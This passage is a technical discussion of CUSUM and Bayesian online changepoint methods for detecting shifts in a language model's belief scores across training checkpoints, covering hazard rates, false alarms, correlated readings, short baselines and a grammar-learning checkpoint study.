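The first term is the time x takes to reach k, and the second is the time S then takes to climb to h. The table shows this checkpoint by checkpoint for a fall of 2 SD, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

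| Checkpoints over which the fall is spread | Alarm at checkpoint | Size of the fall by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a step) | 4 | 2.0 SD |
| 20 | 15 | 1.5 SD |
| 50 | 28 | 1.1 SD |
| 100 | 47 | 0.9 SD |

Real alarms would tend to come somewhat earlier, because random high readings can raise S before the average reading reaches k. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, describes an R package that calculates average run lengths for noisy readings with a steady drift.

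CUSUM handles gradual changes fairly well. In the two slowest cases, the alarm comes after only about half of the decline. A one-sided 3 SD limit would take about 19 checkpoints on average to detect the fall spread over 20 checkpoints, by which time the fall would be almost complete. Retuning the chart makes only a modest difference. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the noise-free alarm for the slowest fall moves from checkpoint 47 to 41.

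### Short spikes

Temporary changes are harder to detect than lasting ones. Suppose a score falls by 2.0 SD and then recovers, so that without noise, successive readings are 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 SD below baseline. With k = 0.5, S rises to 1.5, 2.2, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.9, then declines as the remaining differences from baseline shrink below 0.5 SD, so it stays well under the alarm threshold of 5. A lasting fall of 2 SD would trigger an alarm at the fourth reading.

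A single extreme reading causes a different problem. If x jumps to 5.0 at one checkpoint, S rises from zero to 4.5, just short of an alarm. S then takes nine average readings to return to zero, and a reading only slightly above 1 at the next checkpoint would set off the alarm. Developers might then conclude that the belief had shifted permanently, when most of the evidence came from one checkpoint. A separate 4 SD limit would catch a jump of this size about 84% of the time, and rescoring that checkpoint would show whether the measurement was faulty.

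If brief changes are the main concern, a modified CUSUM chart may work better. Halme and Koivunen describe one that adds a small constant to the log-likelihood ratio at every step, which suits cases where each further checkpoint of delay does more harm than the last. Researchers have used a very similar statistic to detect changes that are visible only for a limited period. Saving checkpoints more often would also help, because the chart could then add up evidence from several readings of the same spike.

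### Noisier scores

S can rise even when the average score hasn't moved. The reset discards low sums and keeps high ones, so greater variation in both directions pushes S up. Bourazas gives the example of a one-sided chart with k = 0.5, h = 3.5 and an ARL of 200. If the SD of the readings doubles while their average stays the same, the expected wait for an alarm drops to about 15 readings.

This could easily happen in training, for example if developers raise the learning rate so that each update moves the model further. The alarm would be correct that the distribution of scores had changed, but the model's average preference for the true answer would be the same as before. Plotting the readings since the chart was last at zero should help tell the two cases apart, because a weakened belief produces mostly low scores and a noisier one produces a mixture of high and low scores.

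## Bayesian online detection and the base rate of change

In the worked series, the CUSUM chart raised its alarm at the sixth checkpoint, after readings of 0.2, −0.4, 0.9, 2.1, 1.6 and 2.5. It used no information about how often beliefs change. A Bayesian method needs that information to calculate the probability that the belief has changed. If a change means a fall of 1 SD, the probability after these six readings is about 81% when a belief changes at one checkpoint in 100, but only 4% when it changes at one in 10,000. In the second case, developers might reasonably wait for more evidence before interrupting the run.

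### The time since the last change

The standard algorithm comes from *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007). It tracks one unknown, r, the number of readings since the last change. Adams and MacKay call r the "run length", which is unrelated to the average run length of a CUSUM chart. At each checkpoint, r either grows by one or returns to zero. The hazard rate, H, is the assumed probability that it returns to zero.

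The monitor stores a probability for every possible value of r. When a reading x arrives, it updates them as follows:

1. For each r, use only the readings since that supposed change to predict the next one, and find the probability density of x under that prediction, π(r).
2. Growth: the new weight of r + 1 is P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H).
3. Reset: the new weight of zero is the sum of P(r) × π(r) × H over all values of r.
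4. Normalise: divide every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1.
5. Add x to the stored count and sum of readings for each surviving value of r.

Step 1 doesn't require developers to know how far a belief will shift. They need only a rough distribution of the possible new averages. Suppose readings have an SD of 1 and new averages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V. After n readings with average m since the supposed change, the prediction for the next reading is normal, with

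mean = nVm / (1 + nV) and variance = 1 + V / (1 + nV).

With V = 9, the prediction immediately after a change is vague, with mean 0 and variance 10. After one reading of 3.0, the prediction has mean 2.7 and variance 1.9. A candidate change therefore becomes more credible if the readings after it agree with one another and disagree with the baseline.

The table shows the algorithm applied to three successive readings of 3.0, with a hazard of 0.0001. For simplicity, the baseline is known exactly and holds until just before the first reading.

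| After | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of 3.0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | – | – | 99.8% |
| Two readings | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10.4% | – | 89.5% |
| Three readings | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1.2% | 88.4% | 10.4% |

After the third reading, the probability of a change is about 90%, and nearly all of that is assigned to the correct checkpoint. A fourth reading of 3.0 would raise the probability of a change to 99.9%.

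*On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, by Fearnhead and Liu, presented a closely related exact algorithm the same year. The algorithm tracks the date of the last change rather than the time since that change. It can also choose between several kinds of model for each segment, such as a flat line or a slope, and find the most probable set of change dates for the whole series.

Adams and MacKay tried their algorithm on measurements from an oil-well survey, stock returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. The changes it found in the oil-well data matched visible jumps, but Adams and MacKay reported no false-alarm rates. They set the hazard at 1 in 250 or 1 in 1,000, which is 40 or 10 times the rate in the running example.

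### A common mistake in the alarm rule

The probability that r = 0 doesn't work as an alarm signal, even though r is zero at a change. In the table, that probability stays at the hazard, 0.01%, throughout.

Steps 2 and 3 both multiply by the same π(r), because a run that ends at this checkpoint still includes the latest reading. If the total of P(r) × π(r) is Q, the growth weights add up to (1 − H)Q and the reset weight is HQ. After normalisation, the probability of r = 0 is HQ/Q, or H, whatever the reading was. A change begins to show one checkpoint later, at r = 1.

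In *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, Youssef (2026) found that an earlier description of his own network-attack detector had mistaken the probability of r = 0 for the changepoint probability. When he fed the detector a shift of 6 SD with the hazard set to 0.001, the probability of r = 0 was 0.001 before the shift and stayed there for the next 50 readings. Once a stream passed 500 readings, the program began discarding old values of r, and the probability started to vary, at one point reaching 1. The discarding caused that variation, so an alarm based on it would have seemed to respond to shifts when it was responding to the discarding. The mistake is easy to make because the documentation for the fast-bocpd package also describes the probability at r = 0 as the changepoint probability.

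In Fearnhead and Liu's numbering, the newest candidate is a change just before the latest reading, which corresponds to r = 1 here. Its probability does respond to the data. With the settings in the table, a single reading of 6.0 would raise it to 99.7%. It is still a poor way to detect smaller shifts, because the evidence accumulates for a change at one date, which gets older with every checkpoint. The r = 1 column in the table never exceeds 0.2%.

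A usable rule adds up the probabilities over several values of r. The simplest version uses the probability of a change within the last w checkpoints, where w must exceed the expected detection delay. A small shift that takes 20 checkpoints to detect will already have left a 10-checkpoint window. Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010), in *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, avoid this problem by using the probability of a change since the last alert. They set the threshold at 0.95 for honeybee dance data and at 0.50 for historical Nile water levels. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) adds up the probability in a window around the most probable date of the change, which allows for uncertainty about when the change began.

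### How the base rate affects the result

The effect of the hazard is easiest to see when there can be only one change and its size is known. In this case the Bayesian method reduces to a test that the mathematician Albert Shiryaev devised in the 1960s. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its update, which in terms of odds is

new odds = (old odds + H) / (1 − H) × f₁(x)/f₀(x).

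In the running example, 20 of 1,000 statements change during 200 checkpoints, so the hazard is about 20 in 200,000, or 0.0001. If a change is a fall of 3 SD, a reading of 3.0 has a likelihood ratio of e^4.5 and multiplies the odds of a change by about 90. For a single candidate date, the odds start at about 0.0001 and rise to 0.009, 0.81 and 73 after one, two and three such readings. The table converts these odds to probabilities and adds two higher hazards.

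| Readings of 3.0 | Hazard 0.0001 | Hazard 0.001 | Hazard 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 8% | 48% |
| Two | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| Three | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Including the later candidate dates changes these figures by less than one percentage point.

The 1% in the first row is low because real changes are rarer than chance readings that far from normal. Random variation puts an unchanged score at least 3 SD below its baseline at about one checkpoint in 740, while a real change comes at only one in 10,000. Most such readings are therefore due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for two of them in a row.

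Real readings vary after a 3 SD fall, so the odds rise less steadily than in the table. A reading of 2.0 multiplies the odds by only 4.5, and one of 4.0 multiplies them by about 1,800. The probability also rises more slowly when the size of the shift is unknown. In the earlier calculation, which allowed for a wide range of new averages, it was 90% after three readings rather than 99%.

Small shifts take far more readings to detect. For a fall of 1 SD, an average reading after the change adds 0.5 to the log odds. The log odds have to rise by about 12 for the odds to go from 0.0001 to 19 (a probability of 95%). Random variation in the readings shortens the wait slightly, and extrapolating from the Shiryaev–Roberts results gives a delay of around 21 checkpoints. A CUSUM chart with h = 5 takes about ten, but it signals on much weaker evidence.

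### Where a hazard rate could come from

Earlier training runs are the most direct source for estimating the base rate. If developers have scored the same kinds of statement at every checkpoint and worked out afterwards which ones changed, they can divide the number of changes by the number of opportunities for change. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) does something similar with labelled medical recordings, using the observed lengths of past segments to estimate how long future ones will last.

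The hazard estimate can be rough. If changes are independent, 20 in 200,000 opportunities gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.00006 to 0.00015. With only two changes, the interval runs from about 0.000001 to 0.00004, a factor of 30. One bad batch of data can also shift many beliefs together, and 20 changes that occur this way provide much less information than 20 independent ones.

Published measurements of forgetting are another possible source for the hazard rate, but they need converting. Gottesman and colleagues found that a model forgot 5.2% of frequently mentioned facts per 20,000-step interval. If developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, that would be a hazard of about 0.0027 per checkpoint, 27 times the rate in the running example. However, their figure counts answers that went from right to wrong, and some of those could have flipped after only a small change in score. A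 large fall in score may also leave the answer unchanged.

Developers can also plant changes, for example by adding false statements to the data of a small trial run, and measure how large the shifts are and how quickly they develop. These measurements help in choosing V. They can't be used to estimate how often beliefs change naturally, because the developers choose how many changes to plant.

The hazard will differ between stages of training, partly because it depends on the spacing of checkpoints. The same rate per training step gives ten times the hazard when checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart instead of 1,000. Fine-tuning also concentrates on a narrow body of material, so beliefs related to it are probably at much greater risk than the rest. The affected group can be wider than intended, as when Nutter and colleagues' model came to treat fictional companies and characters as real.

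A constant hazard also implies that a change is equally likely at every checkpoint, however long the belief has been stable. Agudelo-España and colleagues point out that the expected time to the next change then doesn't depend on the data at all. Adams and MacKay's algorithm allows the hazard to depend on the run length r, so a belief can be more likely to shift again just after it has shifted. Making the hazard depend on the stage of training would be more useful, and Fearnhead and Liu describe that kind of extension as straightforward. For example, developers could use a hazard of 0.01 for the first few checkpoints of fine-tuning and 0.0001 during a quiet stretch of pretraining.

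Saatçi and colleagues instead learn the hazard from the readings. At each step, the algorithm assigns a probability to the next reading. The product of these probabilities measures how well a given hazard explains the series, so they adjust the hazard and the other settings to maximise it. For the bee data, they used 250 video frames containing four changes. Each belief series in the running example averages only 0.02 changes, so a single series provides almost no information about the hazard. Developers would have to add up the log probabilities over all 1,000 statements, or over groups that seem likely to share a hazard.

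### The cost of a wrong hazard

A wrong hazard affects false alarms more than detection speed. In the table, the true hazard is 0.0001, a change is a fall of 1 SD, and the monitor raises an alarm when the probability of a change reaches 95%. The figures are extrapolations from the Shiryaev–Roberts limit of 280, which gave an ARL of about 500. The last column assumes that monitoring continues until an alarm.

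| Assumed hazard | ARL | Detection delay | Chance that the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,400,000 | 26 | 0.3% |
| 0.0001 | 340,000 | 21 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 33,000 | 17 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 12 | 77% |

With the correct hazard, the chance of a false alarm is below 5%. Halme and Koivunen explain that a threshold of 1 − α keeps this chance at or below α. The guarantee fails if the hazard is set too high. Overstating it tenfold speeds up detection by about four checkpoints but makes nearly a quarter of alarms false, while the monitor still reports 95% confidence. Understating it tenfold delays detection by five checkpoints, so for a single belief, developers who are unsure of the hazard are safer setting it too low than too high.

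When the shift is large, an error in the hazard hardly changes the detection delay. For a shift of 3 SD, each reading multiplies the odds of a change by about 90, so a tenfold error in the hazard changes the delay by only about half a reading.

The result also depends on the assumed spread of new averages. With V = 9, a first reading of 3.0 is 18 times as probable after a change as before it. If developers make the SD of new averages ten times as wide, to assume as little as possible, the ratio drops to 3, because the prediction now covers so many extreme shifts that an ordinary one has little probability. Saatçi and colleagues warn that performance is highly sensitive to such settings.

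Shortcuts designed for long series can fail when the hazard is low. To save time, Saatçi and colleagues suggest dropping any candidate value of r whose probability is below a cut-off such as 0.001. Every new candidate starts with a probability equal to the hazard, so if the hazard is 0.0001, this rule would delete each one before later data could support it, and the monitor would never detect a change. Fearnhead and Liu note that their own method can't bring back a discarded candidate either, however strong the later evidence. In their analysis of human DNA, discarding reduced the average number of candidates from over 3,500 to 117. A run of 200 checkpoints doesn't need this shortcut, since keeping every candidate for 1,000 statements takes about 20 million small updates in total.

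### Outliers

One faulty reading can make the basic algorithm assign a high probability to a change in belief. Under the baseline, a reading of 6.0 is almost impossible, whereas a newly changed belief could easily produce it. With a hazard of 0.0001 and V = 9, the probability of a change jumps to 99.7%. If the next two readings are exactly at baseline, the probability drops to 11% and then to 1.4%. Saatçi and colleagues observed the same behaviour in stock-market data, where some apparent changes disappeared as more readings arrived.

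The simplest protection against a faulty reading is to rescore the checkpoint or wait for one more reading before acting. Another is to include faulty readings in the algorithm's model. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is faulty and faulty readings are spread as widely as the new averages that follow a change. Faults are then ten times as common as changes and look the same at first, so a single reading of 6.0 gives only a 9% probability of a change. A second reading of 6.0 would raise that above 99%, because two faults in a row are very unlikely.

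*Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* extends this idea to disturbances that last for several readings. Its method calculates separate probabilities for a passing anomaly and a lasting change, each with its own alert threshold. This could suit a belief that shifts after an unusual batch of data and then recovers. Agudelo-España and colleagues also cite a version of the algorithm that uses β-divergences, which reduce the influence of readings that fit the model badly. All these protections delay the detection of a real change by about one checkpoint, but taking a second reading is much less disruptive than stopping a training run.

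### Setting the threshold by simulation

Developers who don't trust their hazard can still use the algorithm by treating its output as an ordinary score. They set the alarm threshold by simulation, as for CUSUM, but use the highest probability in each unchanged series instead of the highest S.

*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) uses the same approach, taking the most extreme value of its test statistic over a monitoring window in each simulated series. This accounts for the relation between successive values, each of which reuses most of the earlier data. Moen and colleagues emphasise that the threshold applies only to the length simulated. If developers calibrate for a 5% chance of a false alarm over 100 checkpoints and then monitor for 200, the chance will be closer to 10%.

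The simulated series should also reflect uncertainty about the baseline. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) does this by simulating a new baseline sample each time, estimating the normal behaviour from it, and generating 200 unchanged readings that reflect the remaining uncertainty. It tries thresholds from 0.005 to 0.995 and keeps the one closest to one false signal per 200 readings. With 1,000 simulated series, the result was 0.992. One false signal per 200 readings is a lenient target for a training run, because if false signals came independently, about 63% of unchanged series would have at least one.

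Setting the threshold to give a fixed false-alarm rate removes most of the hazard's influence on when alarms occur. For a fall of 1 SD, a 5% chance of a false alarm in 200 checkpoints corresponds to a threshold of about 18% if the assumed hazard is 0.0001 and about 96% if it is 0.01. The two settings flag nearly the same series at nearly the same checkpoints. However, the hazard still affects how likely it is that a flagged belief has changed. If 0.0001 is right, a belief that has just crossed the 18% threshold has probably not changed, so a quick recheck is more sensible than halting the run.

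*Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) compares the two approaches by what developers must specify. One requires them to state explicitly how they weigh detection delay against false alarms, while the other requires only a target ARL and no assumption about how often changes occur. The second seems more realistic for a first belief monitor, because nobody has yet published hazard rates for belief scores.

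### Comparison with CUSUM

When changes are rare, Shiryaev's Bayesian test and CUSUM detect them at about the same speed. Shiryaev's test has the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm, provided that the hazard is constant and correct and that the distributions before and after the change are known. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM comes close to this minimum delay when the hazard is small enough and false alarms are very rare. With a hazard of 0.0001, the Bayesian test therefore probably won't be much faster than CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate.

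Saatçi and colleagues report a comparison more favourable to Bayesian detection. On one sequence of bee dances, their Bayesian method matched the labelled changes well, while a CUSUM chart set to a 5% false-positive rate raised far too many alarms after some changes and none after others. But the Bayesian method also had a much more flexible model of the bee's movements, including how each position depends on earlier ones, and its advantage may come more from that model than from Bayesian updating. The comparison also covers only a single sequence, with 15 changes in the test period.

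The Bayesian method has clearer advantages once a score has started to move. It gives a probability for each possible date of the change, whereas CUSUM gives only the checkpoint where its sum last left zero. These probabilities help developers decide which batches of training data to search first. The method can also withdraw a false alarm within a reading or two, and it can track a belief that falls, recovers and falls again without anyone restarting it. It easily allows different hazards for different stages or subjects.

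CUSUM requires a baseline and the size of the smallest fall worth detecting but, unlike the Bayesian method, no hazard or distribution of new averages. Its state is a single number that anyone can check by hand, and Moustakides's proof covers the worst case rather than an average over assumed change dates. The original Bayesian algorithm has no comparable guarantee when both distributions are unknown. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020) gives one for a modified version of Fearnhead and Liu's method, with bounds on false alarms and a detection delay that matches the known lower limit.

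For most belief monitors, it is reasonable to use CUSUM to raise the alarm and then calculate the Bayesian probability of a change for the flagged statement under two or three plausible hazards. If the probability is above 90% under all of them, the exact base rate hardly matters. If it ranges from 4% to 81%, as in the worked series, there isn't enough evidence yet to decide, and it is worth waiting for the next checkpoint or a fuller set of tests. Both methods multiply likelihood ratios as though the readings were independent, so correlated checkpoints or a drifting baseline would make either one overconfident.

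## Trends, correlated checkpoints and short runs

The average run lengths in the CUSUM tables assume that readings vary independently around an exactly known baseline. Training breaks both conditions. Scores drift as the whole model improves, neighbouring checkpoints share most of their parameters, and a run of 200 checkpoints leaves few for estimating the baseline. Any of these can make false alarms several times as frequent. Some of the remedies also hide real changes.

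### When all the scores are moving

Su and colleagues found that a model's preference for correct answers can keep growing late in pretraining. Suppose this makes a statement's score rise by 0.02 baseline SDs per checkpoint. A CUSUM chart for rises, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, would raise an alarm after about 47 checkpoints, and so would the chart for every other statement with the same trend. The trend can also cause a worse error, which is missing a real fall. By checkpoint 100 the score is 2 SD above its baseline, so a fall of 2 SD only returns it to the baseline, and the chart for falls shows nothing unusual.

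A trend of this kind is easy to recognize, because the sums for many unrelated statements climb together. The simplest correction is to subtract the movement of the control statements:

adjusted x = x − median x of the controls.

Subtraction also removes noise that all statements share. In the earlier example with four wordings, the score had an SD of 0.50, which combined a checkpoint SD of 0.40 and a wording SD of 0.30. If the checkpoint noise were the same for every statement, only the 0.30 would remain, and a fall of 0.5 would be 1.7 SD instead of 1. Real scores probably share only part of their noise, so the gain would be smaller.

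Subtracting the trend in the controls also hides any change that affects them. Controls on the same subject as the monitored statements track the trend best, but if a corrupted batch weakens everything the model knows about geography, geography controls will fall too and the subtraction will remove the drop. Developers should therefore chart the controls' median as well. The subtraction can also leave some of the trend behind. If the controls rise by 2 SD and one statement responds 1.5 times as strongly, a rise of 1 SD remains, which is enough to set off an alarm.

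The other common remedy is to forecast each reading from the previous ones and chart the forecast errors. Suppose the forecast is a running average that moves a fifth of the way towards each new reading. A belief that fades by 0.02 SD per checkpoint produces errors of only 0.1 SD, because the forecast falls with it, so the chart will almost never detect the fade. Even a sudden fall of 2 SD gives errors of 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and so on as the forecast adjusts. Without noise, S peaks at 4.4, short of 5. Adaptive forecasts suit large, sudden changes. Subtracting controls is the better default because established beliefs seem more likely to change gradually.

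As the learning rate falls, smaller updates should make scores less noisy, so a chart that keeps using the original SD can understate later shifts. If a score's SD drops from 0.50 to 0.25 and the chart still divides by 0.50, a fall of 2 current SDs registers as only 1. The controls can help here too, because the spread of their changes between checkpoints gives an estimate of the current noise.

Sometimes drift matters only if it moves the score too far. In *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, Ross allows the underlying value to drift and calculates the probability that it is still inside an acceptable region. For a belief, that region might be any log-likelihood difference above 1.0, where the true answer is at least 2.7 times as probable as the false one.

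Ross tested the idea on a simulated defect rate that climbed from 1% to 4%, with 2% as the limit. The monitor signalled almost as soon as the rate passed 2%, but it also signalled 1.6 times on average before that. Its threshold came from simulations of a steady process. A stricter threshold nearly eliminated the early signals but delayed detection by nine readings. The simulations used to set a threshold for a drifting belief score should therefore include acceptable drift.

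### Correlated checkpoints

Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor compared the attention parameters of successive checkpoints and found cosine similarities between 0.94 and 1, where 1 means that the parameter vectors point in the same direction. This similarity makes it likely, though not certain, that the noise in a belief score is correlated between checkpoints. If a batch happens to lower a score, the score stays low until later updates undo the change.

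The simplest model of this is first-order correlation, in which each reading keeps a fraction φ of the previous reading's deviation and adds fresh noise. Over n readings, the variance of their sum is about

n × (1 + φ) / (1 − φ),

compared with n for independent readings. With φ = 0.5 the variance triples. CUSUM adds up readings, so its sum wanders much further than the tables assume. For a two-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, a rough calculation that treats the sum as a continuous random walk puts the ARL at about 120 when φ = 0.25 and about 50 when φ = 0.5, instead of 465. An ARL of 50 means that 98% of unchanged series would raise a false alarm within 200 checkpoints.

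Raising the limit restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection. With φ = 0.5, keeping the chance of a false alarm in 200 checkpoints at 5% requires a limit of about 17, compared with 7.1 for independent readings. The delay in detecting a fall of 1 SD grows from about 15 checkpoints to about 37.

Developers can instead remove the predictable part of each reading while keeping the baseline fixed:

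error = (x − φ × previous x) / √(1 − φ²).

These errors are independent when nothing has changed, so the standard tables apply. After a lasting fall of 1 SD, though, the first error averages 1.15 and later ones only 0.58, because each low reading partly predicts the next. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the alarm then takes about 28 checkpoints, compared with 10.4 for a 1 SD fall in independent readings. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) reports simulations in which positive correlation also slowed detection, both for its own method, which uses forecast errors, and for CUSUM.

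Retuning the chart of errors to expect the smaller shift, again with a 5% false-alarm chance, gives a delay of about 37 checkpoints, the same as raising the limit on the original readings. With φ = 0.5, each reading carries only a third as much information about a lasting shift as an independent reading would, and rearranging the data can't recover the rest. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) builds the correlation into the likelihood ratio. In its numerical results, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts both come close to the best possible delay, with CUSUM slightly ahead, but the paper assumes that the correlation and the size of the shift are known.

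Developers have to estimate φ, and a short baseline gives a poor estimate. With 20 readings and a true φ of 0.5, the usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 and averages below 0.4. Pooling estimates over hundreds of statements reduces the scatter but not the bias, so it is better to estimate φ from a longer series of controls from an earlier run.

### A baseline from 20 checkpoints

If developers estimate each statement's mean and SD from the first 20 checkpoints, and the readings are independent, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.22 SD and the estimated SD is typically off by about 16%. The table shows how errors of this size affect a two-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, according to Siegmund's formula.

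| Error in the baseline | ARL | Chance of a false alarm in 200 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 35% |
| Mean wrong by 0.22 SD | 165 | 70% |
| SD 16% too low | 120 | 81% |
| SD 16% too high | 2,450 | 8% |
| Mean wrong by 0.22 SD and SD 16% too low | 62 | 96% |

Correlation makes this worse. With φ = 0.5, the standard error of the mean rises from 0.22 to about 0.37 SD.

The problem shrinks slowly as the baseline grows. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, set a one-sided CUSUM chart to an ARL of 100 and estimated only the mean. Even with 1,000 past readings, the true ARL varied substantially from one baseline to another. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, say that the standard limits need many hundreds of baseline readings. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint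 Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends a lower minimum of 100 baseline samples for short production runs. With 25, its chart averaged roughly 24 to 31 inspections to a false alarm instead of the intended 30. That measure is capped for short runs, so the errors look smaller than they would on an ordinary ARL. A training run with 200 checkpoints can't spare even 100 for a baseline.

Adjusting the limit so that the ARL is right on average doesn't solve the problem. Gandy and Kvaløy found that it slightly increases the number of charts with a short ARL. A few baselines happen to produce extremely long waits, like the 2,450 in the table, and these raise the average even though other charts give false alarms early.

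Gandy and Kvaløy propose choosing a limit that works for most baselines. For normally distributed scores, developers would treat their estimated mean and SD as the true values, simulate many baselines of 20 readings, and re-estimate the mean and SD from each. For each simulated baseline, they would find the limit that gives the target ARL despite the errors in those estimates, then adopt a limit high enough for 90% of the baselines. Gandy and Kvaløy describe the added detection delay as modest.

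A self-starting CUSUM chart avoids the separate baseline by updating the mean and SD after every reading. For reading number n, it calculates

W = (new reading − mean of earlier readings) / SD of earlier readings,

multiplies W by √((n − 1)/n), and finds where the result falls in Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. It then converts that position to the matching point of the standard normal distribution. The conversion discounts surprises that rest on little data. A reading 3 estimated SDs from the mean becomes 2.6 after 20 earlier readings and 1.9 after five. If the original scores are normal and independent, the converted ones are too, and the standard ARL tables apply exactly.

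Statisticians disagree about how far this solves the problem. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer argued in 2015 that users with different early readings will still get different ARLs. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires fresh early readings after every restart, so the differences average out. Gandy and Kvaløy consider the ARL for the actual baseline more relevant when a chart keeps that baseline after an alarm, or when several charts share a baseline. These concerns apply to a belief monitor that runs once. If one odd checkpoint shifts the baselines of 1,000 statements together, their errors won't average out within that run.

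Self-starting charts handle slow changes poorly because they keep updating their baseline with new readings, so they gradually come to treat a fading belief as normal. Ross instead keeps the baseline fixed and carries its uncertainty through the Bayesian calculation. This leads to slower detection rather than false alarms. In simulations with a somewhat inaccurate prior, cutting the baseline from 50 readings to five increased the average delay from 7.2 readings to 17.2. With a very vague prior and five readings, the monitor missed 19% of first changes.

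For belief scores, it seems sensible to pool the SD over similar statements, which nearly eliminates the error in estimating it, and to allow for the remaining error in each mean when setting the limit. The baseline should also be replaced when conditions change. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that an estimate can come to be treated as a permanent constant, without anyone noticing, as it passes between departments or programs. It recommends recording how each baseline was made and what should trigger a new one. In training, the triggers would include a new stage, a new data mixture or different hardware.

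### Unevenly spaced checkpoints

The correlation between readings from two checkpoints depends on how many training steps separate them. If the correlation is 0.5 at 1,000 steps and decays exponentially with distance, it is 0.93 at 100 steps and 0.03 at 5,000. Ten closely spaced checkpoints may therefore provide little more evidence than one. On Pythia's published series, a chart that counts every checkpoint equally would give 44% of the weight to the first 0.7% of training.

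Thinning the series to roughly equal intervals of steps or tokens is the easiest fix. Averaging each dense cluster into one reading wastes less data, although that reading will be less noisy and needs its own SD. Developers who have a good estimate of φ can keep every checkpoint by adjusting the forecast to the gap. If φ is the correlation over 1,000 steps and g is the gap in thousands of steps,

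error = (x − φ^g × previous x) / √(1 − φ^(2g)).

With φ = 0.5 and a previous reading of 2.0, the forecast is 1.0 after 1,000 steps but only 0.06 after 5,000.

### Dating changes in a grammar study

The study by Manna and colleagues shows how much the treatment of a short, unevenly spaced series can matter. They trained a 12-layer model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tested it at irregular checkpoints from step 100 to step 30,800. The test, BLiMP, has 67 grammatical categories, each with 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". For each category, they tracked the gap in log perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text) between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

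In 24 categories the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. Manna and colleagues suspect that it first learns which words often appear next to each other and then does not progress beyond this. For example, in a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. Of the 14 failed categories that offered a fair test, they judged that 12 fit this explanation, but they inspected examples rather than fitting a word-pair model.

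They used two methods to date when the good and bad sentences separated. The first, which they call CUSUM, tries a split at every possible checkpoint and picks the one with the largest difference between the average before and the average after. The second came from ruptures, a Python library for dividing finished series into segments.

| Model's preference | Categories | Average date, CUSUM | Average date, ruptures |
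|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The averages hide how widely the CUSUM dates are spread. CUSUM dated 18 of the 67 changes at step 350, the second checkpoint, and another 19 at step 20,000 or later. The ruptures dates all lie between steps 3,450 and 9,750. Manna and colleagues conclude that grammatical structure forms in a critical phase that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000, but only two of the individual CUSUM dates fall in that range. The parameters are better evidence for this conclusion, since the attention layers began to differ from one another between steps 4,000 and 6,000.

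A likely reason for the extreme CUSUM dates is that the formula doesn't allow for the number of readings on each side of the split. An average of two readings is much noisier than an average of 20, so the largest difference will often appear near an end of the series by chance. The usual formula, which Moen and colleagues give, corrects this with a weight:

weighted difference = √(n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (average before − average after),

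where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readings before and after the split. The table shows the effect for 40 independent readings with an SD of 1 and no change.

| Readings before and after the split | SD of the plain difference | Weight | SD of the weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 38 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 5 and 35 | 0.48 | 2.09 | 1 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 38 and 2 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 1 |

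A steady trend makes the plain version even less reliable. If a score rises by the same amount at every checkpoint, the difference between the two averages is the same for every split, so the date depends only on noise. Such trends are plausible here because the planned learning-rate warm-up lasted 32,000 steps and the rate was still rising when the checkpoints ended. Some of the dates at step 350 may still be real, since a model changes quickly at the start of training.

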